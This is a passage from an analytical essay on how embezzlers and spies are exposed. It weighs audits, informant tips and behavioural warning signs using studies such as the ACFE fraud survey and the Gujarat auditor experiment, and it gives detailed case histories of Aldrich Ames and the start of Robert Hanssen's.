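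Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in others it added anonymous comment forms. On average, neither significantly changed how much money went missing, which seems to favour records over people. But Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the data and found that involving villagers had a large effect where no audit was planned, and that the effect disappeared where one was. They argue that people put less effort into watching officials when they expect an auditor to do it.

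### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Dixon's auditors failed partly because they were too close to their client and partly because they examined only what she gave them. Critics of the case for records can fairly object that an audit is only as good as its independence and scope. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how far reform can make auditors more independent.

Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The factories were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, though a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year study of 473 plants.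 About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning. In the second year, the researchers paid more to auditors who were more accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. When the engineers measured the same plants, they found that 59 percent did. The auditors had tended to report readings just under the limit, much as people who want to avoid a bank report tend to deposit $9,000.

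| Particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Independent re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid its auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Auditor assigned at random and paid from the pool | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The reform reduced such false readings by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution when the plant was not paying them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The plants also responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), and the dirtiest plants improved most.

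Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They think the parts depend on each other, because a higher fee without re-checks, for example, would leave room for a bribe. Their separate report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives preliminary results from a related trial of more frequent checking alone, in which government inspectors made four visits a year instead of two. The inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

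India has since adopted part of the reform nationally. Its government published new rules for environmental auditors in August 2025, according to Enviliance's *India Publishes Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to Certify Third-Party Auditors*. The rules provide for assigning auditors at random and bar those with ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country also needs a common pool of fees, because auditors grow lenient when their income depends on satisfying the client.

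Giving auditors better incentives does less to widen what an audit covers. The Gujarat auditors knew which pollutants to measure and where, but they arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could have run its filters only on the day of the visit. In Indonesia, the auditors examined accounts and construction but not who got the jobs, and officials who expected an audit gave more of the work to their relatives. An independent auditor in Dixon would have been more likely to question the invoices, but if he had asked for statements only from the accounts on Crundwell's list, he still would have missed the account she kept for herself.

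## The view that most are exposed by informants or by collapse

Kathe Swanson came across Crundwell's secret account by chance and told the mayor about it. Some investigators think most double lives end in roughly this way. Colleagues who notice odd behaviour keep quiet, and auditors check what the client gives them, so the deception continues until somebody who knows something decides to talk or, in a Ponzi scheme, until the money runs out.

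Some fraud examiners and spy hunters hold this view. In *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, describes whistleblowers as the best method of detection. In *Espionage Against America* (2017), David Major, a retired FBI counterintelligence agent, and Peter Oleson, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official, claim that background investigations have never caught a spy, though they think the investigations deter some people. They give part of the credit for the spy arrests of the 1970s and 1980s to Soviet intelligence officers who secretly worked for the Americans.

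### How 2,402 frauds came to light

ACFE has surveyed its examiners since 1996. For the 2026 edition, it asked each examiner to describe the largest case of occupational fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Occupational fraud is fraud by people against the organisation they work for. ACFE accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable.

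The examiners reported how the organisation first detected each fraud, so their answers describe what raised suspicion, not what proved the case or stopped the thefts.

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months |
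| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| By accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% | 6 months |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 months |
| Confession | 1% | 14 months |
| Other | 5% | – |

Tips have been the most common way of detecting fraud in every edition of the survey. Employees sent 55 percent of them, so roughly a quarter of all cases began with a tip from an employee. Customers sent 21 percent and vendors 11 percent. In the United States and Canada, 74 percent of the victim organisations had outside auditors examine their financial statements, but those audits were the first to detect only 2 percent of the frauds.

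Tips lead partly because of how ACFE draws its categories. Internal audit, management review, document examination, account reconciliation, automated monitoring and external audit all involve checking records or the work behind them. Together they also come to 43 percent, so merging these six categories into one would put it level with tips.

The sample may also over-represent frauds exposed by tips. The examiners chose their own largest cases, and 59 percent of them worked in-house for a single organisation. An employer with a fraud examiner on staff probably also has a hotline, and so gets more tips than a small firm with neither. Only 2 percent of respondents were external auditors, who might have described different cases. The sample also leaves out frauds that audits deter, such as the thefts that Olken's audits seem to have prevented in Indonesia.

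A more serious difficulty is that most of these frauds were short. The median was 12 months, a third ended within six months, and only 5 percent lasted more than five years, as Crundwell's and Madoff's did. The shares in the table come from all the cases, so they may not hold for the long ones. The frauds that organisations learned of from the police had run longest, which would make sense if thieves who get past the internal checks are caught only when an outsider finds them.

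ACFE also asked examiners whether the offender had shown any of 20 behavioural red flags, and they reported at least one in 84 percent of cases. Living beyond one's means was the most common, at 39 percent, followed by financial difficulties at 29 percent. The examiners answered after they had identified the culprit, and hindsight may have made them more likely to recall signs such as an expensive car. Even so, the figures make it likely that many of the employees who sent tips had seen some of the same behaviour.

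Evidence from large companies also favours informants over auditors. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied frauds reported at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in detection, which did not rest mainly on investors, auditors or the SEC. Many of these frauds were committed by a company's own managers against its investors, so the auditor's client was also the suspect. The result may therefore apply less to an embezzler whose employer would be glad to catch her.

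### How long American spies lasted

Nobody has published figures on spies as detailed as ACFE's on fraud. *Cold War Spies* (Taylor and Snow, 1997) comes closest. Its database, built from public sources, records 40 details about each of 139 Americans the government had charged with spying during or just after the Cold War. The paper was meant to explain how the spies were caught, but it does not divide the cases by method of detection. Its main figure is the share of spies caught during their first attempt. Leaving out defectors, this rose from 23 percent of those detected between 1945 and 1977 to 38 percent of those detected from 1978 onwards.

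Many first attempts to sell secrets were hopeless. After 1976, at least 16 people telephoned the Soviet embassy or walked in to offer secrets. The FBI intercepted their approaches, sent agents to buy what they had, and arrested them. Another man told a stranger in a bar, who was an off-duty policeman, that he wanted to sell classified information. Someone else threw a package of secrets over the embassy wall with a note asking for money. The Soviets thought it was a bomb and called the fire department.

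The FBI caught the people who contacted the embassy because it was watching the buyer, not through an informant or an audit of the employee's records. This fits none of the three views particularly well. But these people had barely begun their double lives, and watching the buyer works less well against a spy who has already made contact and uses dead drops.

Taylor and Snow attribute much of the improvement after 1978 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed that year. Courts had often rejected evidence from wiretaps that only the president or attorney general had authorised. The act set up a special court that could approve surveillance in secret, so prosecutors could use the results without disclosing classified information beforehand. The court approved an average of 530 surveillances a year between 1980 and 1994, compared with about 177 a year approved by attorneys general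 between 1965 and 1974.

Herbig's figures for 209 American spies suggest another explanation. She divides them by the date when they began.

| Began spying | Intercepted before passing anything | Under 1 year | 1 to 4.9 years | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 (68 people) | 9% | 20% | 34% | 37% |
| 1980–1989 (74 people) | 39% | 13% | 22% | 26% |
| 1990–2015 (67 people) | 28% | 21% | 33% | 18% |

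According to Herbig, many young enlisted men volunteered to spy for money in the 1980s and usually failed. The authorities may have caught more people on their first attempt to spy partly because more incompetent people were trying. The share intercepted fell after 1990, although the surveillance law was still in force.

The last row probably exaggerates the decline in long careers, which Herbig calls heartening. A spy who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and a careful one who began in the 1990s might still have been spying, uncaught, when she finished counting. The sample has also changed. Of those who began after 1990, 44 percent held no security clearance, and some were never insiders. Marc Knapp, for example, was an unemployed collector of military equipment who tried to sell a fighter jet to a man he thought was buying for Iran.

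Over the whole period, 56 of Herbig's 209 spies (27 percent) lasted at least five years. Major and Oleson report longer careers, with 32 percent of spies intercepted or caught within a year, another 25 percent within five years, another 20 percent within ten, and the remaining 23 percent lasting longer still. They do not give a sample size, so it is hard to explain why their figures differ from Herbig's, in which 44 percent of spies failed or finished within a year.

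Herbig's team collected information on how spies were caught, but her tables do not classify the cases by method of detection. Neither she nor Taylor and Snow can therefore say what share of long-term spies were exposed by informants.

### Sources inside the other side

The better evidence that informants expose spies comes from comparing two periods. According to Major and Oleson, from 1966 the CIA's counterintelligence managers believed that every potential new Soviet source was part of a KGB deception, and the agency stopped recruiting them. Between 1966 and 1974, the FBI arrested one person for espionage, and the military services arrested 13 of their own people for spying for Moscow. The CIA then resumed recruiting. Between 1975 and 1992, the CIA and the FBI each recruited ten Soviet intelligence officers, and the authorities arrested or charged 125 people, 62 of whom had worked for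 Soviet intelligence.

Arrests of Soviet spies rose from at most 1.6 a year to about 3.4. Informants probably account for some of the increase, but the same period also brought the surveillance law, a 1980 law that made it easier to use classified evidence at trial, and the inept volunteers of the 1980s, whom the FBI could catch without any source in Moscow.

Individual cases show more clearly what an informant can do. William Kampiles, a young CIA employee who had been turned down as a case officer, stole the manual for a new spy satellite, took it to Greece and sold it to the Soviets for $3,000. According to Taylor and Snow, he planned to get a job with the KGB, confess to the CIA and become a double agent. But the Soviet officer who bought the manual was already working for the CIA.

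John Walker, who began selling the Navy's codes in December 1967, lasted far longer. Major and Oleson say that the codes let Moscow read 80 percent of American naval communications. Walker brought his brother, his son and a friend into the business. After about 17 years his former wife reported him to the FBI, and he, his brother and his son all stopped spying in May 1985. Taylor and Snow point out that family ties helped both to build Walker's ring and to destroy it.

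Larry Wu-Tai Chin spied for China from the late 1940s until 1985, and for most of that time he worked for the CIA, first as a translator and later as an analyst. He gave the Chinese the names of prisoners of war who had talked to the Americans in Korea, and disclosed President Nixon's wish to open relations with Beijing two years before it became policy. He lived rather opulently, which is the sign that ACFE's examiners report most often, but the usual account is that a source inside Chinese intelligence gave him away. A jury convicted him in 1986, and he killed himself before sentencing.

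Walker's former wife, the source in China and the man who sold the FBI Hanssen's file each had access to a part of the spy's life that his employer could not see, so none of them had to infer anything from drinking, spending or access logs. Informants of this kind are the strongest support for the third view, but an institution can't count on having one. Walker might have stayed on good terms with his wife, and Chin spied for more than three decades before anyone gave him away.

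### When the money runs out

A Ponzi scheme can end even if nobody talks. Suppose a manager invests nothing and spends nothing on himself. Clients deposit $10 million in new money at the start of every year, he reports a 10 percent gain, and clients withdraw a tenth of their reported balances at the end of the year. For nine years deposits exceed withdrawals, and his cash grows to about $42 million. But the reported balances keep rising while the deposits do not, so withdrawals overtake deposits in the tenth year and he runs out of cash in the nineteenth.

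If the clients get scared in the twelfth year and ask for half of their balances, they will want about $62 million. The manager will have about $50 million, so the fraud will end seven years early. The clients may need cash because their other investments have fallen, even if they don't suspect him of anything. Many people needed cash for that reason in 2008, shortly before Madoff confessed.

This arithmetic shows why a Ponzi scheme must eventually fail if deposits stop growing. It does not show how many schemes last that long, because an informant or regulator may stop one while it still has plenty of cash. ACFE's survey does not show this either, since it covers frauds against employers, and Ponzi schemers usually defraud their clients.

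Crundwell did not face the same limit, because Dixon's taxes kept arriving however much she stole. Spies do not face it either. For them, the closest thing to a collapse is the fall of the government that employs them. In 1990 the CIA obtained files of East Germany's foreign intelligence service that identified its spies. Jeffrey Carney, the sergeant whose colleagues had walked in on him photographing documents, had fled to East Germany. He lost his refuge when Germany reunified, and American authorities then arrested him.

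### The same cases counted at different stages

Kampiles's buyer knew about the crime because he took part in the sale. Most people who send tips know much less. An employee may report that a colleague is spending too much, and a customer may report that she has paid the same invoice twice. ACFE counts both as tips in its table, although the first is based on conduct and the second on a record. Dividing a few cases into the four stages of exposure makes this overlap between tips, conduct and records easier to see.

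Two of the cases in the table below are new. Daniel Richardson, an Army tank instructor, telephoned the Soviet embassy after his superiors moved him to a tool room because he was always late. Hassan Abujihaad, a sailor, exchanged emails with a London website that supported violent jihad. Police who searched the home of the website's founder found a disk with the planned movements of a Navy battle group that included Abujihaad's ship.

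| Person | First suspicion | Singling out | Proof | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Allen | Colleagues noticed his copying, boasting and spending | Their report named him | Film of him hiding classified papers | Arrest |
| Rita Crundwell | A stand-in saw an unfamiliar bank account | Payments from it for horses and jewellery | Cheques and false invoices | Arrest |
| Daniel Richardson | The FBI intercepted his call | He came to a meeting with agents posing as the KGB | He handed over a manual and tank circuitry | Arrest |
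| Hassan Abujihaad | Police found the disk in another investigation | His emails to the website | The disk and the emails | He had already left the Navy |

One could cite Allen's case to show the value of warning signs and Crundwell's to show the value of records, but in both, employees volunteered the information. An examiner filling in ACFE's questionnaire could reasonably choose "tip" for both, or could just as reasonably put Crundwell's under "by accident". Choosing "tip" would make informants look more successful without showing that conduct or records mattered less.

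At the later stages, however, records or recorded evidence helped to prove the cases against Allen, Crundwell and Abujihaad, though each had first come to notice in a different way. Richardson's lateness and demotion would fit the critical-path model, but his telephone call brought him to the FBI's attention. Exposure did not end Abujihaad's wrongdoing. The Navy had given him an honourable discharge before police arrested him in March 2007, about six years after the battle group's voyage.

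These four cases are too few to show which method works most often, but they show that counting the cases exposed by tips can't settle the argument between the other two views. A tip passes information to someone who can act on it, and that information may concern a colleague's habits, a bank account or the crime itself. Employers can make reporting easier. In ACFE's survey, frauds lasted a median of 11 months in organisations with a formal way to report them and 17 months in those without, though some of that gap may reflect better controls of other kinds in the organisations with formal reporting. Still, people who will not accuse a colleague of drinking too much may report a strange invoice if they know whom to tell.

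## Aldrich Ames: drinking, spending and bank deposits

In November 1989, a colleague of Aldrich Ames told the CIA's Counterintelligence Center that Ames, who had seemed short of money before a posting to Rome, now appeared to be living beyond his means. Ames had been spying for four and a half years by then, and he continued for another four. Official investigators later reconstructed what his colleagues had noticed, what his bank statements contained and what informants had told the agency, so his case can be used to test all three views.

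### Faults older than the spying

Ames drank, mislaid secret papers and neglected his work. If hiding his spying caused these faults, they should have appeared or worsened after April 1985, when he began. The table compares his record before and after that date, using the findings of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the CIA Inspector General, whose team interviewed more than 300 people.

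| | Before April 1985 | From April 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking | Arrest for intoxication in 1962; drunk at Christmas in 1973 and 1974; too drunk to answer police questions after a traffic accident in Mexico City | Drunk about three times a week in Rome; passed out in a street there in 1987 and at a table with foreign officials in 1992 |
| Security | Left a briefcase of secret papers on a New York subway train; left secret communications equipment unsecured | Left his safe open; wrote secret reports on his home computer |
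| Performance | Poor in Turkey, excellent in New York, weak in Mexico City | Mediocre to poor in Rome; in the bottom tenth of his grade by late 1990 |
| Paperwork | Late accounts, missing reports of meetings | Late accounts, missing reports of meetings |
| Money | About $46,000 in debts and divorce payments | A $540,000 house, two Jaguars, Swiss bank accounts |

Only his finances clearly changed. His drinking in Rome was much like his drinking in Mexico City from 1981 to 1983, when he often got little done after lunch. Both jobs required him to befriend strangers and recruit them as sources, which he had never been good at. One colleague in Rome said that he drank more heavily in 1987 after missing a promotion. Spying may also have added to his drinking, since Ames claimed that he often drank heavily before and during his evening meetings with a KGB officer who came from Moscow. His colleagues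 did not know about those meetings, so they could not tell this drinking from the rest.

Ames had been late with paperwork before he began spying, but he told the CIA Inspector General that afterward he deliberately held back reports on his meetings with Soviet officials. Full reports might have contained contradictions or led the CIA to end the meetings, which were his excuse for seeing the Soviets. The FBI asked two or three times for the missing reports, then let the matter drop because it assumed that Ames, who had a reputation for laziness, was simply slow.

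The CIA would not have learned much by paying closer attention to Ames's drinking. Several managers said that alcohol abuse was common among operations officers and that others were worse than Ames. The Inspector General concluded that drinking does not predict espionage. An investigator looking for a possible traitor in another CIA office had similar trouble with personal faults in general. In October 1988, after reviewing 90 employees and finding ten suspects, he complained of "so many problem personalities" that nobody stood out.

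In other respects Ames fits the critical-path model well. He had a history of drinking and rule-breaking, then a divorce and debts, and his managers responded badly. His case best supports using warning signs for prevention. A supervisor in Mexico City had asked headquarters to assess Ames for alcohol abuse, but his next managers, in the division that ran Soviet operations, never heard about it. The counterintelligence staff later recommended moving him to a less sensitive job because he planned to marry a foreigner, but nobody moved him. If managers had dealt with his problems as they arose, he might never have been in a position to betray nearly all the CIA's Soviet sources. Such problems are a good reason to keep unreliable officers away from secrets, but they don't help identify which officer is selling them.

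### What he earned and what he spent

When Ames separated from his first wife in 1983, he agreed to pay off $33,350 in debts and to give her $12,600 over three and a half years. The total is close to the $50,000 he asked the KGB for. In an interview after his arrest, printed by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, he described smaller debts and said he had overreacted to them. He had planned a single "con game", in which he would sell the KGB the names of supposed CIA sources whom the KGB already controlled. But in June 1985, unprompted, he gave the KGB documents identifying more than ten real sources. He said he could not explain this even to himself.

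Between April 1985 and November 1993, Ames took home $336,164 in pay, or about $3,200 a month. He spent at least $1,397,300 over the same period, more than four times as much. This included $540,000 in cash for a house in Arlington, Virginia, and $455,000 in credit card payments. Investigators ultimately found $1,326,310 of income with no known source. The gap would be hard to miss for anyone who had both sets of figures, but nobody at the CIA had assembled them until 1992.

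Ames's colleagues noticed his spending. One officer in Rome called it "blatantly excessive" and said everyone talked about it. Another knew of telephone bills of $5,000 a month. When Ames returned to headquarters in 1989, several people noticed his capped teeth and expensive Italian suits. These changes began after the crime and were a direct result of it, so they tell us little about whether guilt or strain alters a person's general behaviour.

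Ames hid the source of his money better than he hid his wealth. He usually split his cash into deposits too small for the banks to report. After one meeting with the KGB in 1992, for example, he made twelve deposits totaling $86,700. While stationed in Rome, he carried cash to Zurich and put at least $950,000 into two Swiss accounts, one of them in his mother-in-law's name.

Ames also explained his wealth by saying that it came from the family of his second wife, Rosario, who was Colombian. When the CIA vetted her in 1984, some of her friends said that her family was prominent and wealthy, but nobody checked. Ames told colleagues that she had a share of an inheritance and a family business, and he told friends that an uncle had bought them the house to celebrate the birth of their son. He also had a notarised letter drawn up that described the house as a gift from his mother-in-law. In Rome,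 the security officer raised Ames's drinking and spending with the senior CIA officer there, but the matter seems to have gone no further because people believed Rosario was rich.

### The first polygraph and an innocent colleague

The CIA began to lose its Soviet sources in 1985, and by the autumn of 1986 as many as 30 CIA and FBI operations had failed or run into trouble. Ames and Hanssen had both betrayed some of the same people, but nobody knew about either man yet. On 2 May 1986 Ames took a routine polygraph, his first in ten years. He reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had ever tried to recruit him. He explained that he worked against the Soviets, who might know of him, and that he worried he might be approached in Rome. The examiner went through the questions again, judged him truthful and described him as "bright [and] direct".

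FBI examiners who reviewed the charts in June 1993 thought that this reaction had never been resolved. They also saw signs of deception when he answered questions about disclosing secrets. But the FBI was already investigating Ames as a spy, which may have made it easier for them to see deception. Passing the polygraph in 1986 made him more confident. He also said that he might not have started spying if he had known that he would be tested within about a year, so expecting a test might have been a better deterrent than taking one.

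In October 1986 the CIA set up a group of four to work out why it had lost the sources. The group studied the failed operations but drew up no formal list of suspects. The CIA did not require any of the four to have experience in financial investigation. For a time the group focused largely on a Marine guard wrongly suspected of letting the KGB into the Moscow embassy.

In 1988 investigators turned to the officer in the Soviet division whose heavy spending proved to come from a spouse's inheritance. In some ways this officer looked like a better suspect than Ames, because he or she had trouble getting through routine polygraphs and made damaging admissions in them, though none concerned security. Even after the inheritance had explained the money, the CIA took the officer off sensitive operations, and in the autumn of 1989 investigators still couldn't rule the officer out completely.

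| | The innocent colleague | Ames |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the betrayed operations | Some of them | Nearly all of them |
| Tip from another employee | Spending too much for the salary | Spending too much for the salary |
| Polygraph | Repeated difficulty | Passed in 1986 and 1991 |
| Explanation of the money | A spouse's inheritance | A wife's rich family |
| Was it true? | Yes | No |
| Treatment | Removed from sensitive operations | Kept in posts with access to secrets |

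The innocent officer did worse on the polygraph than Ames. The tips about the two were similar, and both explanations involved a spouse's money. The innocent officer could document the inheritance, but the CIA did not ask Ames for documents. The same investigator handled both inquiries. After spending a year on suspicious wealth that proved legitimate, he may have found it easier to believe that Ames's wealth was legitimate too.

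### Three bank reports and a second polygraph

The employee who reported Ames in November 1989 knew more than most tipsters. The employee knew about the lost sources and that Ames had known about them, and was close enough to the couple to say that Rosario's family was not wealthy. The employee later reported more details, including the couple's travel, landscaping and expensive new kitchen.

The investigator found the price of the house in public records, but no mortgage. In January 1990 the Treasury sent him three reports of large cash transactions: deposits of about $13,000 in 1985 and $15,000 in 1986, and an exchange of Italian lire for $22,107 in 1989. Ames split most of his deposits but had evidently been careless with these. The investigator now had these records and a colleague's tip, and the first deposit dated from the year the sources began to disappear.

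The investigator then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. When he returned, the CIA sent him abroad to interview a source about another case, and later to Berlin to examine East German intelligence files. The team leader knew and trusted him but was reluctant to bring in other financial specialists. The CIA Inspector General believed that nobody else in the Counterintelligence Center would have thought to investigate Ames's finances.

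In December 1990 the investigator asked the Office of Security, which vets CIA employees, to reinvestigate Ames. In his memo, printed by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, he described the house, the car and the cash, but also suggested innocent explanations, such as an inheritance from Ames's mother, help from his in-laws or loans from his credit union. The office checked only the credit union and found that Ames had borrowed $25,000 towards his first Jaguar, which made the car look less suspicious. Security officials later said they had not known the law allowed them to ask other financial institutions.

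Investigators interviewed many of Ames's past and present co-workers. One said he would not be surprised to learn that Ames was a spy, but took this back because Ames did not fit the profile of one. Another thought his wife's family had money. The security officer who assessed the results concluded that they had no implications for counterintelligence.

The interview results reached the Office of Security on 12 April 1991, the day of Ames's second polygraph, but the examiner did not see them. Ames reacted to a question about concealing contacts with foreigners. The examiner stopped after several hours, and a different examiner passed Ames four days later. The first examiner wrote in the file that he did not think Ames was a spy but was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation". Ames said he had used no special technique and that the KGB had told him to relax.

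In July 1991, the CIA sent an officer to Bogotá to ask about Rosario's family. Relying on very limited information, he reported that the family was well known and financially stable, owned a company and had once donated land worth several million dollars for a sports ground. The team had sought confirmation from a third party, as a careful auditor would, but learned mostly about the family's reputation. Even a rich family might not have paid for the house, and only payment records could show whether Rosario's had. With this report and a passed polygraph, the CIA put the Ames inquiry on hold that autumn.

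### Matching deposits to lunches

The CIA and FBI formed a joint team of two people from each agency. By August 1991 it had found 198 CIA employees with access to the betrayed operations and picked out 29 for closer attention. The CIA members, who knew many of the employees, looked for problem officers and people who gave them "some kind of vibes". The FBI members relied mostly on access. Ames was on everyone's list, partly because of his money, though some team members were more suspicious of other officers. When the team interviewed him that November, he twice volunteered that he had once left his safe unlocked, apparently to suggest another reason for the losses. This seems to have made the team more suspicious of him.

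One CIA member of the team compiled a detailed chronology of Ames's activities, including his meetings in 1985 and 1986 with Sergey Chuvakhin, an arms control specialist at the Soviet embassy. The CIA had approved these meetings so that Ames could judge whether Chuvakhin might become a source, but the KGB was using Chuvakhin to collect documents from Ames and bring him cash. Ames had reported only some of the meetings, but FBI files, which he could not edit, recorded others that he had not.

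In June 1992 the investigator asked Ames's banks and credit card companies for his records. Some card statements showed charges of $20,000 to $30,000 a month. When the bank statements arrived in August, the team compared them with the chronology. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997), Ames had usually made the large deposits on the next business day after meeting Chuvakhin.

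Neither the lunches nor the deposits were damning on their own. The CIA had approved the lunches, and the cash could have come from a rich family. Investigators also considered whether it came from smuggling drugs or emeralds in Colombia. But a family gift would not explain a deposit made the day after lunch with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI eventually identified about 14 meetings between May 1985 and July 1986, a period of roughly 300 business days. A deposit made on a random business day would have had about a 5 percent chance of following a meeting. If, for illustration, three deposits each followed a meeting, the probability of that happening by chance would be about one in 10,000. People don't go to the bank at random, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why a few matches were stronger evidence than years of gossip about his spending.

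The records were already available in 1987 and 1988. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General argued that investigators could have found Ames much earlier, since only about forty CIA employees had access to all the betrayed operations. That was few enough to check each person's wealth and unreported Soviet contacts. The CIA Inspector General estimated that neglecting the financial inquiry had alone delayed his identification by at least two years. Both judgments benefit from hindsight, but investigators could have done the search they describe without already suspecting Ames.

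Even after the match, the team did not ask the FBI to open a case. The FBI waited for the team's final report in March 1993 and then began to watch Ames closely. It tapped his telephone and searched his office, where it found 144 classified documents, most of them unrelated to his work. On 15 September, agents searching his household rubbish found a torn note about a meeting in Bogotá. The note made FBI and CIA officials certain that he was a spy. Agents soon found details of his payments and dead drops on a discarded ribbon from his typewriter or printer and in files on his home computer.

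The FBI hoped to catch Ames passing documents but never did. He was due to attend a conference in Moscow for the CIA in late February 1994. Agents feared that postponing the trip again would alert him, so they arrested him before he could go.

### Whether a Russian source gave him away

Some accounts credit a Russian source with the decisive lead. In their book *Circle of Treason* (2012), Sandra Grimes and Jeanne Vertefeuille, the two CIA officers on the joint team, instead credit the team's analysis. They have an interest in that version, so it helps to compare it with the official investigations, which harshly criticized both agencies.

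The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described several leads from informants, most of which set the search back. In 1985 a KGB defector, Vitaly Yurchenko, correctly exposed Edward Lee Howard, but Howard's betrayal then seemed to explain some of the losses that Ames had caused. In 1988 the KGB had one of its officers tell the CIA that the sources had been lost because of careless work, and analysts spent two years on his story. In 1990 a defector claimed that the KGB had recruited an officer who had served in Moscow, where Ames had never been posted. Investigators spent more than a year on this claim before judging it unreliable. In October 1991 a CIA officer produced another report, which the officer had probably invented.

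From 1987 the CIA and FBI also tried to recruit Soviet intelligence officers who might explain the losses. The effort lasted until Ames's arrest but achieved relatively little, partly because Ames had betrayed the CIA's sources. He admitted that he did so in part to remove the people best placed to expose him.

This evidence favours Grimes and Vertefeuille, but it can't exclude a secret source. The full Justice Department report is classified, and the CIA reviewed the Senate report before publication, though the committee said the resulting changes had not substantially altered it. But a decisive early lead is hard to reconcile with the joint team's final report of March 1993, which still listed about 40 people with access and did not single out Ames. If a Russian did name Ames, this most likely confirmed a suspicion that the bank deposits had already raised. FBI staff told the Justice Department's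 Office of the Inspector General that the match between meetings and deposits was enough to justify an investigation.

### The case in four stages

| Stage | What happened | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First suspicion | Soviet sources disappeared in 1985 and 1986 | The damage itself |
| Singling out | Access lists, a colleague's report of his wealth, and deposits that followed his meetings | Records and a tip about visible spending |
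| Proof | A torn note, a ribbon and computer files | His own writings, found by FBI searches |
| Ending | Arrest before a planned trip to Moscow | FBI surveillance |

The second stage partly supports each view. The spending was visible, a colleague reported it, and the bank statements showed what it meant. That report probably mattered a great deal. Ames was the only one of the 29 priority suspects whose finances the team examined, apparently because nobody had reported unexplained wealth in the others. His poor work may have helped keep him under discussion, but a sober and punctual officer with the same access, house and deposits would have left the same evidence.

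A frugal spy might not have left this evidence. In November 1993 the Russians told Ames they were holding $1.9 million for him. If he had left all his payments with them and lived on his salary, his colleague would have had no new wealth to report, and his bank statements would have shown no extra deposits to compare with the dates of his lunches.

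## Robert Hanssen: a private life that reassured colleagues, and logs nobody read

Robert Hanssen hid his KGB money from his colleagues much better than Ames did, but in the late 1980s he deposited much of the cash in a savings account in his own name, at a bank one block from FBI headquarters. Two official inquiries later examined how he had lasted so long. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) was based on more than 200 interviews, including long sessions with Hanssen. The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, chaired by former FBI director William Webster, spoke with Hanssen four times and published *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002).

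### Daily mass and no showy spending

Hanssen's private life did not look like a spy's to his co-workers. He had a wife and six children, went to mass every day and was active in Opus Dei, a conservative Catholic organisation. He was strongly anti-Communist. He had no trouble with drink, drugs or gambling, and he did not spend showily. The Inspector General concluded that his day-to-day behaviour did not suggest espionage. Hindsight usually makes such inquiries more likely to find warning signs, so this conclusion deserves some weight.

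Colleagues found Hanssen odd. He was a dour, awkward loner who let people know he thought he was cleverer than they were. One supervisor called him a "religious zealot" and the "strangest person" he had worked with at the FBI. But his strangeness seemed to fit a rigid, pious man, and nobody connected it with selling secrets to Moscow.

Hanssen fits the start of the critical-path model. His father, a Chicago police lieutenant, abused him emotionally. From a young age he loved James Bond, and he collected a Walther PPK pistol, a Leica camera and a shortwave radio, and opened a Swiss bank account. None of this came out when he applied to the FBI. The model's later stages fit him less well, because his career stalled in the 1990s, long after he first approached Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, in November 1979. He told the Webster commission he had needed money to support a growing family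 in New York. The Inspector General thought the flaws Hanssen brought to the FBI probably mattered more than anything that happened to him there.

Three people outside the FBI learned what he was doing. In the spring of 1981 his wife, Bonnie, found him in the basement reading a message from the GRU. He played it down to her, and also told a priest and a lawyer. According to Hanssen, the priest absolved him, said he need not turn himself in, and suggested giving the money to charity. He broke off contact with the GRU and made several $1,000 donations to Mother Teresa's order. The authorities knew nothing about this first period of spying until Hanssen described it after his arrest. All three people had professional or personal reasons to keep his secret. The view that informants expose most spies depends on people like them deciding to talk, as John Walker's former wife did.

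### Breaches that left no mark on his file

Hanssen's handling of secrets was much more visible than his spying. The Inspector General and the Webster commission describe a long series of breaches.

| Period | What Hanssen did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before his first approach to the GRU | Spent hours reading files on Soviet spying that his job did not require | Nobody monitored the file room |
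| Early 1980s | Told people in other FBI divisions and other agencies about Soviet sources | Nothing |
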